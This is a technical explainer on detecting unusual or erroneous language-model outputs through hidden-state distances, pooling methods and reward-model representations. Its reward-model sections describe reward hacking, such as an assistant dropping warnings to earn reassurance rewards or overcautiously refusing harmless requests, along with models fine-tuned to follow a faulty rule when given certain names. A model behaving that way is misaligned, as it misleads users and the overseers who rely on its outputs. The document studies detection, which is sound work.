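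| Score | BBC summaries only | All four sources |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.300 |
| Relative distance, summary vectors | 0.053 | 0.385 |
| Both, by percentile rank | 0.250 | 0.415 |
| Separate model that checks the summary against the article | 0.337 | 0.381 |

Much of the distance's success came from separating the sources. When the researchers discarded summaries by the combined score, they removed those of chats and Reddit posts first, and almost no news summaries until 30% of the total was gone. The distance still had some value within unfamiliar sources, with a tau of 0.177 for CNN and the Daily Mail and 0.314 for chats, though each figure comes from only 100 summaries.

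The classifier that was best at recognising CNN articles predicted ratings less well than the relative distance did. Its tau over all four sources was 0.213 with summary vectors, compared with 0.385 for the relative distance. A score that separates sources almost perfectly can still rank outputs poorly for review.

The pharmacist's answers are most like the summaries in the BBC column, because they come from one assistant and cover familiar subjects. In that column, perplexity was more useful than distance, and the model that compared each summary with its source did better than both.

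### Wrong answers from decoder-only models

Ren and colleagues expected their method to work with decoder-only models but did not test any. *LPDS* applied the output distance to seven such models, from the Llama, Qwen and Phi families, to predict wrong answers to reasoning problems. The problems varied the names and numbers in templates, such as a question about how long someone takes to peel and cook shrimps.

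For each template, the researchers took up to 200 responses in which the model had solved a variant correctly. They averaged each response's hidden states about two-thirds of the way up the model, fitted a Gaussian to these averages, and measured how far responses to other variants lay from it. AUROC is the probability that a wrong response scores higher than a correct one to the same template. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

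| Score | School maths | Finance | Engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the response | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Mahalanobis distance, problem | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Mahalanobis distance, response | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Distance to the 10th neighbour, response | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Edit distance, response | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.76 |

This is good evidence that output vectors from decoder-only models can reveal errors on familiar problems. It is weaker evidence that input vectors can't, because the researchers represented the problem by averaging fixed word vectors, which lack the context that hidden states contain.

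The last row suggests that hidden states add little. The edit distance in that row counts the token edits between a response and the most similar correct one, adjusted for length. It uses only the text, and it came within 0.04 of the Mahalanobis distance on all three datasets. Most of the errors that the hidden states revealed were therefore also visible in the wording.

The setting also favours both distances because every correct response to a template follows the same steps, so a response that departs from them is probably wrong. For one template, the researchers found mostly correct solutions at low distances, small arithmetic slips at medium ones and severe failures at high ones. Output B, with one changed dose in an otherwise correct answer, most resembles the arithmetic slips. The pharmacist might get a similar benefit by comparing each answer only with correct answers to the same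 kind of question, but she is unlikely to have 200 of those for each kind.

These models also wrote fairly short worked solutions. Newer reasoning models often write thousands of tokens before they answer, and averaging over all of them could hide one wrong step.

### Different problems with the same answer

Output vectors can also fail when outputs are very short, because different problems can have the same answer. The sum 1 + 3 and the integral of $x$ from 1 to 3 both equal 4, so a model that writes only the result produces the same text for both. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Embedding Trajectory for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Mathematical Reasoning*, call this pattern collapse. In their set of easy arithmetic problems, the answers contained 16,136 tokens but only 14 distinct ones, while a sample of 10,000 tokens from translations contained 2,980 distinct tokens.

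When Llama2-7B was fine-tuned on simple arithmetic word problems and tested on five other collections, the Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of 0.603 with input vectors and 0.445 with output vectors. With GPT2-XL, a smaller and older model, the figures were 0.832 and 0.793, so the drop in AUROC depends on the model as well as on the kind of output.

Their remedy uses the path that a text's vector takes through the layers. At each layer $l$, they compute the squared Mahalanobis distance $M_l$ from the familiar texts at that layer, and then average the changes between neighbouring layers:

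$$S = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} |M_l - M_{l-1}|,$$

where $L$ is the number of layers. Suppose one answer has distances of 10, 12, 11 and 12 at successive layers, and another has 10, 30, 12 and 12. Both end at 12, so the last layer alone can't separate them. The average changes are about 1.3 and 12.7.

This trajectory score raised the AUROC to 0.926 for Llama2-7B and 0.949 for GPT2-XL. In Llama2-7B, the vectors for familiar problems settled in the last layers, while those for unfamiliar problems kept changing. Wang and colleagues take this to mean that the model had largely finished reasoning about the familiar ones. This is plausible, but the size of the changes doesn't show what the layers were computing.

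The trajectory score was much less useful for finding errors. Its Kendall correlation with the correctness of Llama2-7B's answers was only 0.16, although the correlation for the output distance was even lower, at 0.06 or below.

The score also hasn't worked reliably on other material. Saghir adapted it to score inputs to a 0.6-billion-parameter model. With inputs matched for length, the adapted score reached an AUROC of 0.805 on spam, but only 0.533 on attempts to bypass safety training, 0.415 on hateful tweets and 0.411 on toxic chats. This is not a direct replication, because the original score is for generated text. I would still want to see it work on ordinary prose before using it on medical answers.

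Longer outputs may avoid the collapse. Wang and colleagues tested written-out solutions and found AUROCs from 0.40 to 0.92, depending on which areas of maths they compared. But they embedded the solutions with a sentence encoder, so the test provides little evidence about the policy's hidden states. Most of the pharmacist's answers are paragraphs, and collapse is a bigger risk for short replies such as "Yes, you can take both", which could answer hundreds of different questions.

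### Confident errors

A trace of uncertainty in the hidden states can help detect an error only if the model was uncertain. On the school maths problems in *LPDS*, the largest Llama model was usually more confident when it was wrong. Perplexity had an AUROC of 0.319, so a wrong response had lower perplexity than a correct one in about 68% of comparisons. The Mahalanobis distance still reached an AUROC of 0.867, which shows that a confident error can lie far from correct responses. But the error has to change the solution in some other way. If an assistant has learned a wrong dose as a fact, it may write the dose just as it would a correct one, with nothing unusual in its hidden states.

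Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, studied errors that a model has learned to make. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to answer correctly when the prompt contained a name from one group and to follow a faulty rule when it contained a name from another. The reference set contained easy questions with names from the first group. In the test, detectors had to pick out the prompts that called for the faulty rule from a set of harder questions with new names from both groups.

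No detector worked for every model and task. One of the better ones extends the Mahalanobis distance by looking for directions in which the unlabelled test data varies unusually. It averaged an AUROC of 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama. On questions where the faulty rule gives the right answer, it scored 0.926 on Mistral and 0.806 on Llama. On questions where the two behaviours gave different answers, it scored 0.964 and 0.766. Since the detector could still distinguish the behaviours when their answers matched, much of what it picked up was probably the name or the way the model processed the question.

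Names certainly helped detection. In an earlier version with one fixed name per behaviour, the Mahalanobis distance generally did better on Mistral. Adding more names made detection worse or no better on all but one task. The problem with wording also affects the policy's hidden states, since a surface cue in the prompt can change the distance more than the error does.

Yeats and colleagues found a related problem with three other statistics of a model's internal states, including how spread out the hidden states are. They planted errors in template answers, such as "The answer to 'What is 20 x 30?' is 607". The statistics changed when an answer contained an error, but they differed more between maths, history and counting questions than between right and wrong answers.

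To solve this, they compared each answer with altered copies of itself. For an answer of 12, they computed the same statistic for copies that gave 13, 9 and 15, and used the average as a baseline. The copies share the answer's subject and wording, so the comparison cancels most of the effect of both. On the three subjects together, this raised the AUROC by more than 34 points.

That idea suits output B well. The pharmacist's software could replace 50 mg with 5, 20 and 100 mg and check whether the original stands out. But Yeats and colleagues tested errors in text that the model had not written. When an assistant writes 50 mg, it has usually given that number a high probability, so the copy with the correct dose could stand out instead.

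### When the policy changes

An outside reviewer who receives only text can't use the hidden states of the model that wrote it. She could instead run each prompt and answer through an open model, whose hidden states would still reflect the prompt. But those states would reflect the open model's predictions, not the original model's uncertainty about its own answer.

Training the policy changes its hidden-state space, so access to that space alone isn't enough. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) compared the hidden states for a set of held-out entities before and after training. The average cosine distance between the old and new states reached about 0.11 under ordinary supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers. It stayed near 0.05 with self-distillation, which also uses the model's own predictions as a target. In Adeola's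 test, near-copies with a wrong fact were on average only 0.008 from their originals. That test used a sentence encoder's space, so the scales may differ, but retraining could plausibly move a text further than a new error does.

Reinforcement learning seems to shift a model's representation space less than supervised fine-tuning does. In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026), Elcock, Shen and colleagues trained four models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on maths and code. Reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers caused much smaller changes than supervised fine-tuning. Under supervised fine-tuning, the representations moved further from their starting point at each checkpoint, even when behaviour that had changed, such as flattering the user, partly returned to normal. A reviewer therefore can't assume that old reference vectors still fit just because a new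 version behaves like the old one.

Small changes in hidden states during training can matter if they favour style. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, followed a 1.5-billion-parameter model through training on maths problems. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks each hidden state into features that people can often interpret, and kept the same features throughout. The largest change in a feature's average activation was 0.013 at layer 6 and 0.060 at layer 27, near the output. Training strengthened features for arithmetic symbols, paragraph breaks and new reasoning steps, and weakened features for the things and units in the problem. If the same happened in a medical assistant, distances between late-layer hidden states could become more sensitive to layout and less sensitive to whether a dose is in milligrams or micrograms.

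Even a shift that is identical for every text can change the ranking if the reference vectors come from the old policy. If training adds the same vector $\delta$ to every new text's vector $z$, the squared Mahalanobis distance becomes

$$M(z+\delta) = M(z) + 2\,\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu) + \delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta.$$

The last term is the same for every text, but the middle term varies. On a single axis with mean 0 and variance 1, a shift of 2 moves an answer at −2 to 0, and its score falls from 4 to 0. The same shift moves an answer at 0 to 2, and its score rises from 0 to 4, so the two answers swap ranks.

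Running the whole reference set through the new policy removes the mismatch between old and new vectors. This requires the original questions as well as the answers, because the hidden states depend on both. Alternatively, the company could keep an old version of the policy and use it to embed every new answer. That would also make the vectors comparable, but the hidden states would no longer reflect the new policy's predictions as it wrote the answer.

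The pharmacist's colleagues at the company could measure how much retraining the policy changes the ranking by scoring the same few hundred questions and answers with each version, using a reference set embedded by that version. The texts are identical in both runs, so any change in an answer's rank comes from a change in the embedding space.

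## Hidden states of reward models

A reward model normally stays fixed while the policy trains against it, so its vectors for old and new outputs remain comparable until someone retrains it. Like the policy, it processes the question together with the answer. But its training favours features that predict which of two answers people prefer, and these may be only weakly related to whether an answer contains a new error.

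### What preference training keeps

To build a reward model, developers usually take a language model, replace the step that predicts the next word with a linear layer that outputs a single number, and train it on pairs of answers to the same question. In each pair, people have chosen one answer and rejected the other. If $h$ is the hidden state at the last token and $w$ holds the weights of the linear layer, the reward is $w \cdot h$ and the loss for a pair is

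$$L = -\log \sigma\big(w\cdot h_{\text{chosen}} - w\cdot h_{\text{rejected}}\big), \qquad \sigma(a) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a}}.$$

If the chosen answer's reward is higher by 2, the model gives an 88% probability that people prefer it, and the loss is 0.13.

The two answers being compared address the same question, and anything that adds the same amount to both rewards cancels. Training therefore puts little pressure on the model to represent their subject, except where it affects which answer is better. A feature that differs between the answers and predicts the choice, such as correctness, length or tone, lowers the loss.

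A reward model can learn a preference for formatting from few examples. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) added a small number of misleading pairs to about 72,000 ordinary ones. In 0.7% of the training pairs, the preferred response differed from the rejected one only in its use of bold, and in 1.4% only in being formatted as a list. The resulting model scored bold text higher in 89.0% of test comparisons and lists higher in 92.5%.

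Such preferences aren't always easy to predict from the training data. In another of their training sets, the chosen examples were shorter on average than the rejected ones (623 tokens against 707), yet the model's rewards correlated positively with length (0.533). Some of this correlation may exist because the longer test answers were better.

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists paragraph breaks and exclamation marks among the known biases of reward models. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) found an internal feature that responds to guidance and encouragement, such as an offer of further help, and raises the reward.

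To locate some of these features in the hidden states, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, studied five reward models. For length, they took correct solutions to school maths problems and had a language model make them wordier, which raised the average from 171 to 477 words. They subtracted the average last-token state of the short versions from that of the long ones and scaled the result to length 1. This gives a direction $p$, which they could then remove from any hidden state:

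$$h' = h - (p\cdot h)\,p.$$

Removing one direction from the hidden states cut the correlation between reward and length on a separate benchmark from 0.611 to 0.067 in the oldest of the five models. Average accuracy on that benchmark across all five fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. Length therefore affected the oldest model's rewards largely through this one direction. Several newer models had the opposite bias and penalised wordy correct answers, possibly because their developers had selected training data to discourage wordiness.

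A reviewer could remove the length direction from every vector before computing a novelty score. With a Mahalanobis distance, she would also have to drop that dimension, because its variance would be zero. Fein and colleagues measured how removing the direction changes rewards, not distances, so its effect on the novelty ranking is unclear. A Mahalanobis distance might already give length little weight if length varies widely in the reference set.

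Hedging is a harder case because it can be part of the content, as in medical advice. When a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure", the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%, and removing a hedging direction reduced this drop. But the same direction could also separate "must stop" from "should probably stop" in medical advice.

Some stylistic features don't reduce to one direction. The five models' rewards also correlated weakly with how closely a response resembled the typical writing of particular language models, at about 0.1 on average and 0.2 to 0.4 for some of those language models. Fein and colleagues class this as a bias that a simple linear correction does not fix.

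### Why look for novelty in this space

A policy trained against a reward model can learn to produce answers that earn a high reward without being better, which is called reward hacking. For example, a medical assistant might learn that reassuring answers score well and start leaving out warnings. A company that uses rewards to decide which answers reach users would want human reviewers to read the answers whose rewards are least trustworthy. Answers unlike the reward model's training data are natural candidates.

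One way to find unreliable rewards is to train several reward models and see where they disagree. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (Lou, Yan and colleagues, 2024) did this with three models and found that training a policy only on low-uncertainty rewards gave better results than training it on all rewards. Measuring distance between hidden states needs only one reward model. There is some evidence that a single model's internal states indicate when its judgements are unstable. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) found a separable pattern for instability after breaking the states into sparse features.

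Detecting unreliable rewards is different from detecting new errors, though. An answer with a wrong dose, for example, may produce quite ordinary hidden states in the reward model.

### InfoRM and the information bottleneck

The most extensive case for measuring distance in a reward model's space comes from Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*. Their reward model, InfoRM, compresses each text into a vector of 128 or 256 numbers and computes the reward from that vector alone. Its training maximises

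$$I(S;Y) - \beta\, I(X;S \mid Y),$$

where $X$ is the text, $S$ is the compressed vector and $Y$ records which answer people preferred. The mutual information $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The first term favours vectors that predict preferences, and the second penalises any further information about the text. This is an information bottleneck, and $\beta$ sets how tight it is.

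These quantities are hard to compute, so the actual training uses an approximation. For each coordinate of the vector, the model outputs a mean $m$ and a standard deviation $s$, and the coordinate's value is drawn from that distribution. The penalty for one coordinate is

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\left(m^2 + s^2 - 1 - \ln s^2\right).$$

A coordinate with $m = 0$ and $s = 1$ for every text is pure noise and incurs no penalty. The penalty applies when a coordinate departs from these values, which it must do to carry information.

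Suppose one coordinate records length, with a mean of 1 for the longer answer in a pair and −1 for the shorter one, and a standard deviation of 0.5. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value that worked best in the researchers' tests, the coordinate adds about 0.16 to the training loss per pair. Guessing gives a preference loss of 0.69. If people choose the longer answer in 80% of pairs, knowing the length can lower the preference loss to 0.50. This reduction of 0.19 is larger than the added 0.16, so the coordinate is worth keeping. If people choose the longer answer in only 60% of pairs, the preference loss falls by just 0.02, and training would shrink the coordinate towards noise.

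The bottleneck removes features that predict preferences poorly, but it can keep a style that people reliably prefer. By the same calculation, a coordinate that recorded the dose in every answer would add a penalty of 0.16 and improve preference prediction by almost nothing if the dose rarely determined which answer people chose.

Li and colleagues similarly object that compression cannot guarantee the removal of a bias that the objective does not refer to. To test this, they added "Yes, you are right." to one response in 80% of their training pairs. In 70% of those pairs, they added it to the chosen response. The table shows how often each model then picked the better response in a clean test and in a test with the phrase added to the worse response.

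| Reward model | Clean test | Phrase on the worse response |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 86.4% | 79.7% |
| InfoRM | 86.4% | 84.0% |
| Trained to ignore the phrase | 87.2% | 86.2% |

Compression removed much but not all of the phrase's influence. The third model uses Li and colleagues' own method, which needs a label for the bias, so it can't help with a style that nobody has thought to label.

### Distance from earlier responses

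Miao and colleagues used the compressed vectors to look for reward hacking. Their reference set was the responses the policy wrote before reinforcement learning, when it had only learned to imitate example conversations. They fitted one Gaussian to the vectors of these responses, then measured the Mahalanobis distance from it to the vector of each response the policy wrote after reinforcement learning.

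They also turned the distance into a statistical test. If the reference vectors are Gaussian in $D$ dimensions, the squared distance $M$ of a familiar response follows a chi-squared distribution, with cumulative distribution function $F_D$. The p-value is

$$p = 1 - F_D(M),$$

the probability that a familiar response would lie at least this far out. In 128 dimensions, familiar responses have an average squared distance of 128, and the p-value drops below 0.01 at about 168. The researchers count any response below a chosen level, such as 0.01, as an outlier, and use the share of outliers to track how severe the hacking is during training.

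The formula makes the p-values look more exact than they are. Before the test, the researchers apply a further mapping to the vectors, which makes hacked responses stand out more. They also keep only vectors within a high-probability region to make the distribution closer to Gaussian. If that filter removes the outer reference responses, the fitted variances shrink, and more than 1% of ordinary responses could get p-values below 0.01. It is probably safer to use the p-values to rank responses than to treat them as error rates.

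The tests covered four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, and 15 datasets, including general instructions, questions with false premises and safety prompts. In all 60 combinations, the hacked responses lay far from the reference set, while the policy's normal responses overlapped with it. The combinations are not independent, however, because they share a training recipe and a labelling method.

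GPT-4 labeled the responses, with instructions to mark one as hacked if it severely repeated itself, refused a harmless request out of excessive caution, or strayed far from the question. In one example, the response correctly answers a question about soil for cacti, then adds advice about moving a succulent outdoors. Such responses often differ from earlier ones in length, tone and structure, so a generic sentence encoder, or even a count of repeated phrases, might also detect many of them. Comparing InfoRM's distance with those simpler scores would show how much the reward model's space adds.

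The labels also leave out factual errors. A concise, polite answer that gives a dose of 50 mg instead of the correct 5 mg meets none of the three criteria, so the results don't show whether it would be an outlier in InfoRM's space.

### Why the same responses look different in another space

Miao and colleagues compared three distance formulas in InfoRM's space, using Llama2-7B's responses to general instructions. Mahalanobis distance clearly separated the hacked responses from the rest. With straight-line distance, the groups overlapped heavily. With cosine distance, every group had a sharp peak near zero, which suggests that nearly all the vectors pointed the same way.

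This can happen with the earlier reference set, which has variances of 4 and 0.01, if its centre is moved from (0, 0) to (10, 0). A response at (10, 0.5) still has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 25, but its cosine distance from the centre is only 0.001.

Miao and colleagues then replaced InfoRM with a standard reward model and plotted the responses in its space. The vectors were more scattered, and the outliers did not reliably correspond to hacked responses. They conclude that the pattern is unique to InfoRM's space and that their distance-based methods apply only there. This matters for anyone hoping to use an existing reward model, because most are trained without a bottleneck. The same responses can be outliers in one reward model's space but not in another's, even though both models learned from preferences.

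The evidence for this contrast is a visual comparison, with no AUROC or false alarm rate for either space. Miao and colleagues attribute the difference to InfoRM removing information unrelated to preferences, but the number of dimensions could also explain it. InfoRM's vectors have far fewer dimensions than the roughly 4,000 of a standard model's hidden state, so a shift in one direction is easier to see. A shift of five standard deviations adds 1.5 times the usual variation between familiar responses in 128 dimensions, but only 0.27 times in 4,000. Reducing the standard model's states to 128 dimensions with an ordinary method, such as principal component analysis, would help separate the two explanations.

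### Closer to the training data, with more disagreement

In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report what looks like the opposite pattern. They trained Qwen3-14B on preference pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a policy without a separate reward model. DPO's $\beta$ is unrelated to InfoRM's, and a higher value is meant to keep the policy closer to its starting point. They then trained each version further on school maths problems, using the average reward from three small reward models.

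They measured distance in one of the three reward models. For each response, they averaged the second-to-last layer's hidden states over all tokens, then took the cosine distance from that average to the centre of a sample of the reward model's training data. They measured disagreement as the standard deviation of the three models' rewards.

| DPO setting | Distance to training data | Disagreement between reward models |
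|---|---|---|
| 0.310 | about 0.175 | 1.80 |
| 1.000 | in between | 2.03 |
| 2.379 | about 0.163 | 2.09 |

With more conservative training, the distance was smaller and disagreement was higher. The paper's introduction and conclusion describe responses moving away from the reward model's training data, but the measured distances show the opposite.

The rank correlations are perfect, at −1 for distance and +1 for disagreement, but each is based on three settings of one policy, with no repeated runs reported. Three values have only six possible orders, so a perfect correlation in a given direction has a one-in-six chance of occurring at random. The change in distance is also small, equivalent to about one degree in the angle from the centre, and another run could easily reverse the order.

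The two measurements also come from different responses. Sahoo and colleagues measured distance after DPO but before the further training, while the disagreement comes from that training. The distances therefore can't show where the responses lay once the policy began exploiting the rewards.

### Which differences could explain the conflict

| | InfoRM | *Pessimism's Paradox* |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | Mahalanobis | Cosine, from the centre |
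| Vector | Compressed vector that determines the reward | Second-to-last layer, averaged over tokens |
| Reference set | The policy's responses before reinforcement learning | The reward model's training data |
| Reward model | Trained with a bottleneck | Trained without one |
| Responses measured | After reinforcement learning | Before the further training |
| Comparison | Hacked with normal responses | Averages for three policies |

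The distance formula is the best-supported explanation, because cosine distance failed to separate hacked responses even in InfoRM's space. The lack of a bottleneck could also be a sufficient explanation, given what Miao and colleagues saw in a standard reward model. Either difference would make a clear link between the cosine distances in *Pessimism's Paradox* and reward hacking unlikely.

The choice of formula could also explain how distance and disagreement can move in opposite directions. In the example with variances of 4 and 0.01, the training data barely constrain how the reward should change along the second axis. One reward model might learn the weights (1, 5) and another (1, −5). Both give the response at (14, 0) a reward of 14, but they give the response at (10, 0.5) rewards of 12.5 and 7.5. The second response, on which the models disagree strongly, has a small cosine distance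 but a large Mahalanobis distance.

Miao and colleagues derive a general version of this link. If the reward is a linear function of fixed features, and the data place the true weights within a certain region around the estimated ones, the lowest plausible reward for a response $z$ is approximately

$$\hat r(z) - c\sqrt{M(z)},$$

where $\hat r$ is the estimated reward and $c$ reflects how uncertain the weights are. The uncertainty therefore grows with the Mahalanobis distance. The derivation assumes that the two answers in a preference pair are independent, which is doubtful because they answer the same question. Directions that mainly reflect the question's subject largely cancel within pairs, so the reward could be less certain along them than the distance suggests.

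Pooling may matter too. A standard reward model usually computes the reward from the last token's hidden state, so an average of the hidden states over all tokens can miss a change that affects the reward, or reflect one that doesn't.

Distance from each reference set also measures something different. A policy can move away from its own earlier responses while moving towards the reward model's training data, for instance by adopting a format common in that data. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, the reward model's training data were general conversations and the further training used maths problems. If the measured responses were also maths solutions, much of the distance could reflect subject and layout.

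The two studies therefore don't strictly contradict each other. Researchers could compare them directly by scoring the same set of responses using both formulas, both kinds of reward model, and both reference sets.

The pharmacist can run a simpler check before using a reward model's space. She could take some correct reviewed answers, change only the dose, and compare the rewards. If the rewards hardly change, the model has probably not learned to treat the dose as important. The hidden states could still encode the dose, because the reward depends on only one direction in them, but compressing them through a bottleneck would probably remove it. This could make a padded answer easier to find and output B harder to find.

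## Pooling a long output into one vector

Using hidden states as the representation requires choosing how to pool them into one vector. With some pooling methods, a mistake confined to one line of a long answer barely changes that vector.

### Four ways to pool

Let $h_1, \dots, h_T$ be the hidden states of a text at one layer. Mean pooling averages them. Last-token pooling keeps only $h_T$. Maximum pooling takes the largest value that each coordinate reaches at any token, so different coordinates can come from different tokens. Attention pooling is a weighted average,

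$$r = \sum_{t=1}^{T} a_t h_t, \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{\beta\, q\cdot h_t}}{\sum_s e^{\beta\, q\cdot h_s}},$$

where $q$ is a learned vector and $\beta$ sets how concentrated the weights are. With $\beta = 0$, every token has the same weight and the result is the mean. With a large $\beta$, nearly all the weight falls on the token with the largest $q\cdot h_t$.

Suppose three tokens have the values 6, 0 and 0 on one coordinate. The mean is 2, the last token gives 0 and the maximum is 6. Attention pooling with $\beta = 1$ and a $q$ that selects this coordinate gives 5.97. If the first value is −6 instead, the mean is −2, but the maximum is 0 and attention pooling gives almost 0. Maximum and attention pooling can therefore magnify a departure in one direction and hide an equally large one in the other.

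The best pooling method depends on the task. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) compared pooling methods for detecting environmental, social and governance content in text. Last-token pooling did best on environmental content, and maximum pooling did best on social and governance content. In *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories* (2025), classifiers that averaged over all the tokens of a story did poorly, while attention weights often concentrated on a single token.

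The last token's hidden state may not be enough to represent a long answer. It can depend on everything before it, but *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) points out that each state holds earlier context only in compressed and filtered form. For example, a dose mentioned in the second paragraph may have little influence on the state at the final full stop.

There is also good evidence for the mean. Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026), in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, gave Qwen3-14B image captions and had it imagine each scene in 128 tokens. They checked whether captions of similar images had similar vectors. The average over the generated tokens matched the images better than any single token, maximum pooling or attention pooling did. Its agreement with an image model was 0.410, compared with 0.184 for the average over the prompt, on a scale where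 1 is a perfect match.

That test scores a vector by how well it captures the topic of a whole text. An answer that recommends 50 mg has the same topic as one that recommends 5 mg, so the mean can be the best summary of an answer and still be a poor way to detect output B's error.

### How averaging dilutes an error

Suppose an error shifts 10 tokens by 3 standard deviations each along some direction. In a 100-token answer, the mean moves by $10 \times 3/100 = 0.3$. If the tokens are independent, the mean has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{100} = 0.1$, so the error moves it by 3 of its own standard deviations. In a 1,000-token answer, the same error moves the mean by only 0.03, which is about 0.95 of the mean's standard deviation of 0.032.

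In general, an error that shifts $k$ tokens by $\delta$ standard deviations moves the mean by

$$\frac{k\,\delta}{\sqrt{T}}$$

of its own standard deviations. Making the answer four times as long halves the effect.

Real tokens are not independent. Neighbouring tokens often belong to the same phrase, so their states tend to be similar, and the mean varies more than the formula assumes. An error can also alter the states of later tokens, because the model computes each state from the text so far. Answers also differ in subject and style, so each has its own average, and this variation does not shrink as answers get longer. The table shows how each change affects the example.

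| Assumption | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Independent tokens | 3.0 | 0.95 |
| Correlation of 0.5 between neighbours, 0.25 two apart, and so on | 1.7 | 0.55 |
| Error also shifts half of the answer's tokens by 0.1 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Answers' own averages have a standard deviation of 0.2 | 1.3 | 0.15 |

In the third row, a shift of 0.1 in each later token is too small to notice on its own, but over 500 tokens it contributes more than the error itself. Whether a wrong dose has such a lasting effect probably depends on whether the rest of the answer refers back to it.

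These figures also assume that the reviewer knows which direction to check. A shift of 3 standard deviations adds 9 to the squared Mahalanobis distance. In 768 dimensions, that squared distance has a standard deviation of about 39 across familiar texts, so even the error in the short answer could go unnoticed.

Answer length can distort the novelty ranking even when everything is computed correctly. If token vectors are assumed independent, the means of 100-token answers have about three times the standard deviation of the means of 1,000-token answers. In a reference set that contains both, the short answers largely determine the spread, so long answers tend to score as less novel.

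### Small edits in longer sentences

Keuren, Ponsen and Bagheri (2026), in *Finding Meaning in Embeddings*, measured how much a single added word changes encoders' embeddings of a sentence. For each sentence, they created up to three copies with "not" inserted at a random place, and up to three more with an article such as "the" inserted instead. They compared each copy's embedding with the original's by cosine similarity.

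The researchers call the plots of the two sets of similarities Concept Separation Curves. The curves are apart if an encoder reacts differently to "not" and to an article. Their overlap ranges from 0, where they are completely separate, to 1, where they coincide. The researchers computed the overlap for a full collection of sentences from web pages and for a subset of short sentences, nearly all under 10 tokens.

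| Encoder and language | Overlap, short sentences | Overlap, all lengths |
|---|---|---|
| GroNLP, Dutch | 0.09 | 0.29 |
| LaBSE, Dutch | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| LaBSE, English | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| Weighted word counts, English | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| MPNet, English | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Including longer sentences made the curves harder to tell apart for most encoders, and Keuren and colleagues conclude that length is probably the strongest limit on their method. Even in the full collection, almost two-thirds of the sentences had fewer than 20 tokens, so the effect could be larger for a page-long answer. Weighted word counts use no neural network but show the same pattern, which suggests that much of the effect comes from fitting more words into one vector.

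The overlap is only a rough measure, because a "not" in a random place often makes a sentence ungrammatical without reversing its meaning. It also doesn't measure which edit moves the vector further. With FastText word vectors on short Dutch phrases, the articles moved the vector more than the negations did.

The MPNet result is especially hard to interpret. Adding one word often produced a vector almost opposite to the original. Other studies got ordinary similarities from all-mpnet, a related encoder, so the set-up may have been faulty.

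### Texts with the same mean

Hofmann and colleagues designed AP-OOD (attention pooling for out-of-distribution detection) to use information that the mean discards. They illustrate the problem with texts of two tokens, each represented by a two-dimensional vector. Familiar texts have one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while out-of-distribution texts have one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). Both kinds of text have a mean of about (0, 0), so no distance between the means can separate them.

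Their solution starts from the split of the Mahalanobis distance into directions, which Ren, Fort and colleagues also used. With $\bar h$ for the mean-pooled vector and $\mu$ for the centre of the reference set,

$$M(\bar h) = \sum_{j=1}^{D} \big(w_j\cdot \bar h - w_j\cdot\mu\big)^2 .$$

One valid choice of $w_j$ is an eigenvector of the covariance matrix divided by the square root of the variance along it. AP-OOD then replaces the mean with attention pooling, using a separate set of token weights for each direction:

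$$s_j(x) = \sum_t a_{jt}\,(w_j\cdot h_t), \qquad a_{jt} = \frac{e^{\beta\, w_j\cdot h_t}}{\sum_s e^{\beta\, w_j\cdot h_s}}, \qquad N(x) = \sum_j \big(s_j(x) - m_j\big)^2 .$$

Here $m_j$ is the same weighted average computed over all the reference texts joined end to end.

In the two-token example, take $w = (1, 1)$ and $\beta = 1$. The tokens of a familiar text have values of 2 and −2 along $w$. The token at 2 gets a weight of 0.98, so $s \approx 1.93$. Both tokens of an OOD text have a value of 0, so $s = 0$. The two kinds of text now lie 1.93 apart. (In their own run, Hofmann and colleagues computed the weights from straight-line distance, which works better in so few dimensions.)

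Training finds the directions from familiar texts alone, by minimising the average $N(x)$ over these texts minus $\sum_j \log \|w_j\|^2$. Without the second term, training could shrink every $w_j$ to zero and make every distance zero. For a fixed direction with $\beta = 0$ and variance $v$, the best squared length of $w_j$ is $1/v$, so training gives low-variance directions more weight, as the Mahalanobis distance does.

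Attention pooling can also reduce dilution. In the 1,000-token example, suppose one direction $w_j$ lines up with the error, familiar tokens have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 along it, and $\beta = 1$. Shifting 10 tokens up by 3 then moves $s_j$ by about 7 of its standard deviations, compared with 0.95 for the mean. Shifting them down by 3 has almost no effect, because those tokens then get very little weight. A second direction pointing the opposite way would detect that shift, but training might not produce one.

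### Results on summaries and translations

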